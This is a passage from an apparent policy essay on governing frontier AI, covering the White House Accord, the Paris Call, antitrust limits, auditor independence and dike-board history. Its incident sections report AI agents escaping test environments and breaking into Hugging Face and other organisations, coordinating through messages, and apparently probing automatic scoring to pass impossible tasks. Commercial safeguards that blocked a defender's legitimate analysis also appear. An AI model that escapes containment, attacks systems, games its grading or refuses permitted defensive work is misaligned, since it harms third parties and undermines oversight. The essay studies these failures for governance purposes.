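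An American or French company could train a highly dangerous model on C's chips without reaching the limit, because none of its computing counts. A Chinese company that used 900 H100s to study crop diseases would exceed it. The rule requires neither company to test its model, protect the weights or report accidents. The Bureau might attach such conditions to individual licences, but they would not apply to companies that don't need a licence.

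The rule removes two safety measures in the withdrawn 2025 rule, which would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and attached security conditions to a special authorisation for data centres. The Bureau never enforced either measure, so their repeal removes a possible tool but does not weaken any protection that was in effect.

Some of the new requirements would still be useful in a rule aimed at safety. Operators would need to know who ultimately owns their large customers, and regulators would need to add up computing across connected sites and keep checking after delivery. A safety rule would have to measure computing the same way for customers of every nationality and make access to very large amounts depend on evidence about the model. It would also have to cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule appears to leave out because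 it applies to chips that have gone abroad.

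## What have firms pledged, and who checks them?

Companies have also promised some safety measures that no law requires. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The members pay for safety research and develop common methods for testing and protecting models. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six had agreed to share information about their models' weaknesses, threats to the models, and worrying new capabilities. If developer A belonged to the Forum, it could quickly warn the other members about a new way to steal weights. Hospital group E would hear of it only if a member passed the warning on. The Forum also can't order a member to hold back a model.

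### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
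- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor has the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what it intends. If A installs a filter that it expects to stop half of all dangerous requests, and the filter stops half, the auditor can truthfully report that it works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

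CNA (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to check against. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

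### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It covers more kinds of organisation than the Accord but is no more binding. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

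Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to work on incident reporting and early warnings. They agree only to explore whether a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help.

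The shutdown promise doesn't cover other people's copies of an open-weight model. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards. The declaration says that everyone is responsible according to their role, but it gives no specific duties to compute operators, downstream modifiers or deployers.

Official versions of the Paris call differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and describes the declaration as still open to others. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results,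 but the Canadian text does not.

| Signatory | Forum (members in 2025) | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (for xAI) | No | Yes | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | No | No | Yes |
| Sakana AI | No | No | Canadian list only |
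| United States | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Not applicable | No | Dutch list only |
| China | Not applicable | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI, the two large developers that own very little of their hardware, signed both pledges. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon and Oracle signed neither. Amazon is the largest cloud operator. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. No Chinese developer signed either pledge.

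The Accord's commitments concern a company's own models, so more signatories would not have closed the gap in protecting rented machines. Nvidia, for example, promised nothing about who uses its chips.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but his government didn't sign the declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, doesn't object to its contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up.

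### What competition law lets rivals agree on

The companies that signed the Accord are competitors, so competition law limits what they can agree on at their regular meetings. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by their effects on competition. Courts have not ruled on most of the agreements AI developers might want, but the general principles suggest which ones are legally riskier.

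| Agreement among rival developers | Probable legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a new attack | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Publish a safety test that any firm can use | Low |
| Hold every member to the same security standard | Moderate, and lower if outsiders can meet it too |
| Refuse to rent from any host that fails the standard | Higher, because it is a joint boycott |
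| Delay new models together | Highest, because it limits what customers can buy |

Good intentions are a weak defence in American antitrust law. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said the society should put that argument to Congress. European law is somewhat more permissive. It can allow an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings real benefits, passes a fair share of them on to consumers, goes no further than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

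Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious, because companies have colluded to hold safety measures back. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak standard and present it as a joint commitment to safety.

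Standards can also shut out competitors. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a plastic alternative. A security standard that only the richest developers could afford might have a similar effect, even if no one intended that.

Congress has sometimes limited antitrust liability for companies that work together. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats, but it was temporary and lapsed for some weeks in 2025. Another law lets companies register joint research and standards work with the government, which reduces the damages they would owe if a court later found a violation. The Defense Production Act lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements between firms and gives the participants a defence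 against antitrust claims.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause similar work too. They recognise that this could conflict with antitrust law. In one version, the developers all hire the same auditor, who tells them when to pause. Rivals would then have less need to share secrets directly, but they would still have agreed to stop together. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball thinks developers need a government or private body to pass safety information between them without breaking antitrust law.

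A narrow exemption for sharing warnings seems easy to justify, since it does customers very little harm. An exemption for joint delays is more dangerous, because companies could legally slow down competition whenever it suited them. That risk would be smaller if a public authority had to approve each delay and could end it. A law requiring every developer to pass the same test before release avoids most of the difficulty, because firms that only comply with it haven't made an agreement with each other.

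### What happened in the chemical industry

Even a legal agreement may not change what its members do. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared stricter laws and a lasting loss of public trust. At the end of the 1980s, their main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, with codes covering pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. Every member had to commit to the codes, but for more than a decade no outside body had to certify that members were following them.

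In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American chemical facilities had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by how harmful each chemical is and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

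Their comparison is inconclusive because firms with persistent pollution problems may have had more reason to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used the characteristics of the owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The estimate holds only if an owner's other plants affect pollution at this one solely by making membership more or less likely.

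The two economists got a very different result for accidents. In a companion paper from the same year, they estimated that membership made accidents at a plant about two-thirds less likely. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A shared code can help firms do what is already in their interest, and members may have learned a lot from one another about preventing explosions.

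If AI follows the same pattern, the Forum and the Accord will do most good where a failure is expensive for the developer itself, such as the theft of its weights. They will do less to protect a hospital from criminals who use a developer's model to attack it. The comparison isn't exact, because Responsible Care had no outside audit in those years. The Accord includes one, so much depends on how good the audits are.

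### Private verifiers with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose making outside checks compulsory but having private firms carry them out. In their scheme, called regulatory markets, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government audits the regulators and can revoke their licences.

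Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators mainly because governments lack the staff and technical knowledge to keep up with AI, and private regulators could pay for both out of their fees. A developer would prefer a lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when one is too lenient. This is feasible for common failures, which the government can count, but much harder for rare disasters.

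Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per developer per year, and a careless verifier lets the chance rise to 1 in 100. If the verifier has ten clients, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a careful verifier it is about 90%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of verifier the government had licensed. To find out, the government would have to repeat some of the verifier's tests itself or study near misses.

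Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose to be overseen by a government-authorised private body, and would then have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, people harmed by someone who misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. This protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball wants whole companies to be certified instead of individual models, because models change almost weekly and a company's internal practices matter too. He also wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. He is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that has campaigned for laws of this kind.

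How many developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If A expects to pay $40 million a year in claims over misuse, and certification costs it $15 million, it will join. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their users do, A may expect to pay only $5 million, and will stay out. The protection also hurts victims, who could recover their losses only from the criminal, if at all. That may be a fair exchange if certification prevents enough harm. Ball's case therefore depends on how good the private bodies are, as Hadfield and Clark's does.

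California's Senate Bill 813, as it stood in the spring of 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private verifiers. Developers certified by these verifiers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and take complaints about misconduct. The register would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but companies would still choose which auditor to hire. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

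In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training, while an ordinary auditor might not arrive until the developer was ready to release it. But evaluators who depend on a company for their access, and perhaps their pay, may hesitate to embarrass it. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the regulator, which puts them in a much stronger position than an evaluator whom the developer can remove.

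### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Under the usual system, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

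Their trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly picked 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent engineers went back to some of the plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated their measurements;
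- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were largely false. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

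The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate change, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Those polluters apparently expected the regulator to act on an honest report of a serious violation, since it could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

The researchers changed everything together, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. But there is a good reason to combine them. Suppose an auditor earns 1 million a year from a client and would lose the next four years' fees by reporting a violation. If engineers recheck one report in five and catch every lie in the reports they recheck, the penalty for lying must exceed 20 million to outweigh the 4 million at stake. If somebody other than the client assigns the auditors, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, so a small penalty is enough.

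The Accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors. If each company picks and pays its own, as shipowners do with the societies that certify their ships, the arrangement will resemble the old audit system in Gujarat. Reputation gives an AI auditor some reason to be honest, especially if it has many clients and would lose them all in a scandal. But the auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, and a plant that wanted a favourable report may have valued a reputation for leniency.

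The six companies could copy much of the new system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign auditors and set the auditors' fees, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. This would probably raise few problems under competition law if the outside body kept each company's secrets from the others. The cost would be small for firms of this size.

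Random assignment would be harder in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and some of them already work for the developers. With six companies and perhaps four qualified auditors, the same pairs would recur often. Rotating auditors would still help, as would barring them from selling other services to companies they might have to assess. Governments could also train more auditors or lend experts from their own testing institutes.

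Repeating a test may be easier with AI models than it was with smoke in Gujarat. Smoke from a chimney changes from hour to hour, so an engineer who measures it later may get a different reading even if the first was accurate. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The copy has to be the version that customers used, with the same safeguards, and the second team needs as much access as the first.

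Deciding what to measure is a more serious problem. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure particles in smoke and what the legal limit was, so it was clear when a report was false. AI auditors have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, so two honest auditors could test the same model and disagree. A company could also satisfy its auditor by doing well on a narrow set of tests while its model remained dangerous in other ways. Changing how auditors are paid would make them more willing to report what they find, but it would not improve their tests.

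Honest reports must also go to someone who can act on them. In a related experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers arranged for the regulator to inspect some plants about twice as often. Average pollution hardly changed, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme cases and many of the extra inspections found smaller violations. The Accord has no regulator. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and if the directors read about a serious fault and release the model anyway, they will have broken a promise that no one can enforce.

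## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about divided duties?

The Accord and the Paris Call followed a summer of accidents. Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered other organisations' computers during training or testing. In the most serious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to share.

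### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. These are the main dates, mostly from that report:

- **8 May:** An agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed.
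- **26 May:** Agents got through, and an OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cyber tests and advised that the run need not stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
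- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests within six hours.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

OpenAI had three chances to stop the tests before the attack, and the first came more than six weeks before it. One team saw the agents leaving messages for each other in May, and the staff who answered the June alert saw the same thing. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand the significance of these messages in early July. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It now plans to define which behaviour staff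 must escalate and who may decide to pause a test.

Hugging Face had less information but recognised the danger sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in. The company removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

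For several days, each company had part of the explanation. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an address belonging to OpenAI during its investigation. The two companies made the connection on the day they compared their evidence.

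| Duty | Who could have done it | Who did it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | OpenAI; the supplier of the faulty software; users who left credentials public; Hugging Face | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Detect | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days from the start of the attack; 9 days for OpenAI to link it to its agents |
| Stop | OpenAI, by ending the tests; Hugging Face, by shutting the agents out | Both, separately | At most 5 days for Hugging Face; 8 days before OpenAI began ending the tests |
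| Report | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Both | 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI to tell Hugging Face and 10 to tell the public |

The attack may also have faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident, don't know why this happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that some 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a similar organisation.

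Other firms were involved in smaller ways. The agents used a program that a customer of the compute operator Modal was running on Modal's machines. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Modal's technology chief said the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet, and that nobody had breached Modal's own platform. In cloud computing, the operator usually secures the machines and the customer secures what runs on them. This division gives the operator little reason to look for a customer's mistake, even though it may be able to see it.

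### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. California has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

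| Duty | Who could have done it | Who did it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | OpenAI; the portal's operator | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Detect | OpenAI; the portal's operator | OpenAI | One to three months after the access |
| Stop | OpenAI; the portal's operator | Nobody knowingly, since the discovery came later | Not applicable |
| Report | OpenAI | OpenAI | 10 to 40 days after the discovery |

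Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly, which helped OpenAI recognise its own part. The Australian government, however, had to wait for OpenAI to search its records and decide to share what it found. Until then, the government had no reason to check what else the agents had seen or to fix the weakness. A delay near the upper end of that range would be far longer than the 15 days California allows for reporting incidents covered by its law.

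### One contractor and four developers

The other cases came from tests involving Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. Its test environments contained fictional companies for the models to attack and should have had no internet connection. Some were connected, and the models entered the systems of real organisations.

Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular built the environments for Anthropic's affected tests. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on 30 July that three Claude models had entered three organisations' systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that Anthropic later found a fourth case. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own incident with Irregular, in which a model attacked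 a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. This incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, although some press reports confused the two.

Meta announced the next day that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal*, says Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage. It confirmed the incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, on 18 September according to MediaPost's *Google Confirms AI Model Hacked Companies In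 Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

| Duty | Who could have done it | Who did it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Irregular; each developer, by checking the connection before the test | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Detect | Irregular; each developer; the organisations entered | Irregular for Meta and Google; Anthropic in its own review | Seven to thirteen weeks before Google knew |
| Stop | Irregular; each developer | No person in Google's cases, where Google says the model stopped by itself | During the tests |
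| Report to the public | Irregular; each developer | Each developer, separately | Anthropic on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August, Google on 18 September |

The companies described their responsibility differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic had told its model it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue "due to a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Google emphasised that its model had stopped once it recognised a real company. Irregular acknowledged that Meta's and Anthropic's cases came from the same problem with its test environments. It added that no model had broken out of a secure environment, that the problem no longer existed, and that it was preparing a paper on safer testing.

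Anthropic's description fits the evidence better than Meta's, at least as a guide to preventing a repeat. Irregular may well have made the original mistake, but a developer that sends a model trained in hacking into another firm's test environment can check for itself that the environment is closed. If each firm would catch an open connection nine times out of ten, two independent checks would miss it only one time in a hundred, but the firms would miss it every time if each assumed the other had checked. A contract could prevent this by naming the person at each firm who must confirm that the connection is closed before a test begins.

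Because four developers used the same contractor, Irregular, one fault spread to all of them. However, Irregular could also recognise the four cases as one problem, while four separate contractors might each have treated their case as a one-off. Irregular says it told all four companies in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). But the public, including other testing firms that might have made the same mistake, learned of the problem in stages over seven weeks. Irregular could have published a warning in July without naming its clients.

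### Failures inside one firm and failures between firms

The Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure inside OpenAI. OpenAI chose the test, disabled the safeguards, ran the environment and received the alerts, and it could have stopped the test without anyone else's permission. A clearer division of duties among developers, hosts and customers would not have helped much if the staff who saw the warning signs still had no rule for when to end a test. Evaluators embedded in the company might have raised the alarm in May or June if they had been free to examine internal tests as well as models nearing release. Wijk and colleagues first arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack.

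Some failures did arise between firms. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same events separately until 20 July because neither knew that the other's incident was related. A shared incident desk could have matched the two earlier if both firms had sent it technical details, including alerts that OpenAI then considered unimportant. A less obvious example is that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, because safeguards designed to stop attackers also blocked a victim. Developers could arrange in advance to give verified security teams fuller access in an emergency, and Hugging Face has told the companies concerned about its experience.

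The Irregular cases arose almost entirely from gaps between firms' responsibilities. No single company had to be very careless, since each could believe that the other had closed the connection. Google made its own decision to stay silent afterwards, but that silence affected others, because a firm that keeps a harmless accident private withholds a lesson that might prevent a harmful one.

Hirshleifer's distinction between best-shot and weakest-link duties helps explain why prevention failed in such different ways. Containing the agents was a best-shot duty, because they had to get past several barriers in turn to reach Hugging Face, and one good barrier would have stopped them. Once they were on the internet, defending against them became a weakest-link duty, because they could look for any organisation with a weakness, and the least protected one was most exposed. It therefore takes much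 less effort for a developer to contain its agents than for everyone else to defend against them.

### How far the companies' own accounts can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. Even the outside review of the Hugging Face attack had limits. OpenAI restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

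The two reports explain the agents' attack differently. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass impossible tasks. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would do little to prevent such attacks.

There are too few cases to say how often such accidents happen. Anthropic's four cases amount to about one in 35,000 of the runs it reviewed, but many of those runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among exposed runs could be much higher. OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to California's attorney general. The two companies' counts don't reliably measure how careful each one is, because they may count different things and a company that searches its records thoroughly will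 find more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. These include only incidents that somebody noticed and was willing to disclose.

The cases also can't show whether developers should test models themselves or hire a contractor. The worst attack started in OpenAI's own environment and the smaller ones in tests with Irregular, but nobody has published how many comparable tests of each kind were run. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. That would make accounts of individual incidents more reliable, but to compare firms, somebody would also need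 to collect incidents from all of them under one definition.

### The official inquiries and California's lawsuit

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, a coalition of 15 American states demanded an explanation from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on 24 August, and California served one in October.

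California then filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. California alleges under its Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. It also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

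The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and calls the attack foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with already public material, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

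OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and open effort to deal with it. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is asking a judge to order changes to the company's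 practices. Those changes could matter more than the penalties.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing law will struggle to decide who is liable when agents act across several organisations. The Hugging Face case is fairly easy in this respect because all the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI. The tests with Irregular would be harder for a court, because one firm supplied the model and another built the environment. California's lawsuit may not resolve that question, and an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google, Meta or the contractor all four had used.

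## How have other domains shared duties across fragmented property?

The rules for a dike or an oil field with many owners have to bind every owner, unlike a court order against one company. Landowners and oil companies have tried several ways of making such rules, and historians and economists have studied how well each worked.

### Dikes and water boards

People in coastal Flanders were building dikes, drainage channels and sluices in the tenth and eleventh centuries. Individual landowners maintained them, while local magistrates checked the work and punished neglect, according to Soens's *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain*. Elsewhere in the Low Countries, similar systems lasted much longer. *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving* (van Tielhof, 2023) reproduces a 1789 drawing of numbered posts along a river dike, each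 marking the start of somebody's stretch.

The duty to maintain the dike came with the land. *Juridische verkaveling van publieke taken*, a legal history, calls this a double allotment because the community first divided up the rights to use land and then attached a share of the common work to each right. Farmers could do their share themselves, often in months when they had little other work. An official called the dike reeve inspected the stretches of dike with his board, using a ritual of set questions and answers.

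The heaviest penalty was loss of the land. The count of Flanders could take the land of any owner who couldn't or wouldn't pay for maintenance or repairs. He usually let one or more large landowners organise the work, collect the money and keep the land of anyone who didn't pay. On parts of the Dutch and German coast, an owner who gave up planted a spade in the dike, and whoever pulled it out took over the land and the duty.

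Assigned stretches of dike had the same weakness as Hirshleifer's island, since one neglected stretch could flood everybody. The assignments also became unfair as the landscape changed. When inland soil sank, a dike that had protected a small coastal community came to protect a whole region, but the coastal farmers still had to maintain it. Inland owners resisted paying for a dike they had never needed before. In some places the coastal farmers abandoned their land because the burden was too heavy.

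Van Tielhof blames an outdated division of this kind for the scale of the Christmas flood of 1717, which killed more than 2,000 people in the province of Groningen. Farmers in the coastal villages were still supposed to use their own labour to maintain sea defences that protected much of the province. Soens instead points to the enclosure of salt marshes, which used to absorb some of the sea's force. Van Tielhof replies that landowners built only summer dikes on the marshes before the floods of 1686 and 1717, and fully enclosed the marshes afterwards.

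The alternative was common maintenance, in which a public body hired workers and the landowners shared the cost. In Flanders, local water boards began taking over the work in the thirteenth century. By then townspeople, abbeys and nobles were leasing out much of the land, and an absentee owner could send money more easily than repair a dike. Van Tielhof finds that every Dutch province eventually adopted common maintenance, though some places took centuries. The change often required inland owners to pay too.

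| Task in a Flemish water board | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Vote on major works and elect the board | The assembly of landowners |
| Pay | Landowners, at a uniform rate for their land, within two or three weeks |
| Manage the work | Two to five "sluice masters" and a clerk who kept the accounts |
| Inspect the dikes and judge disputes | Dike magistrates |

Tenants had no vote, although a flood would ruin their crops. In *Water, Politics, and Society*, Morera (2023) notes that France also limited voting to landowners. Even small landowners gradually lost influence, as some Dutch boards moved their meetings from the local church or sluice to a town hall and barred people with little land.

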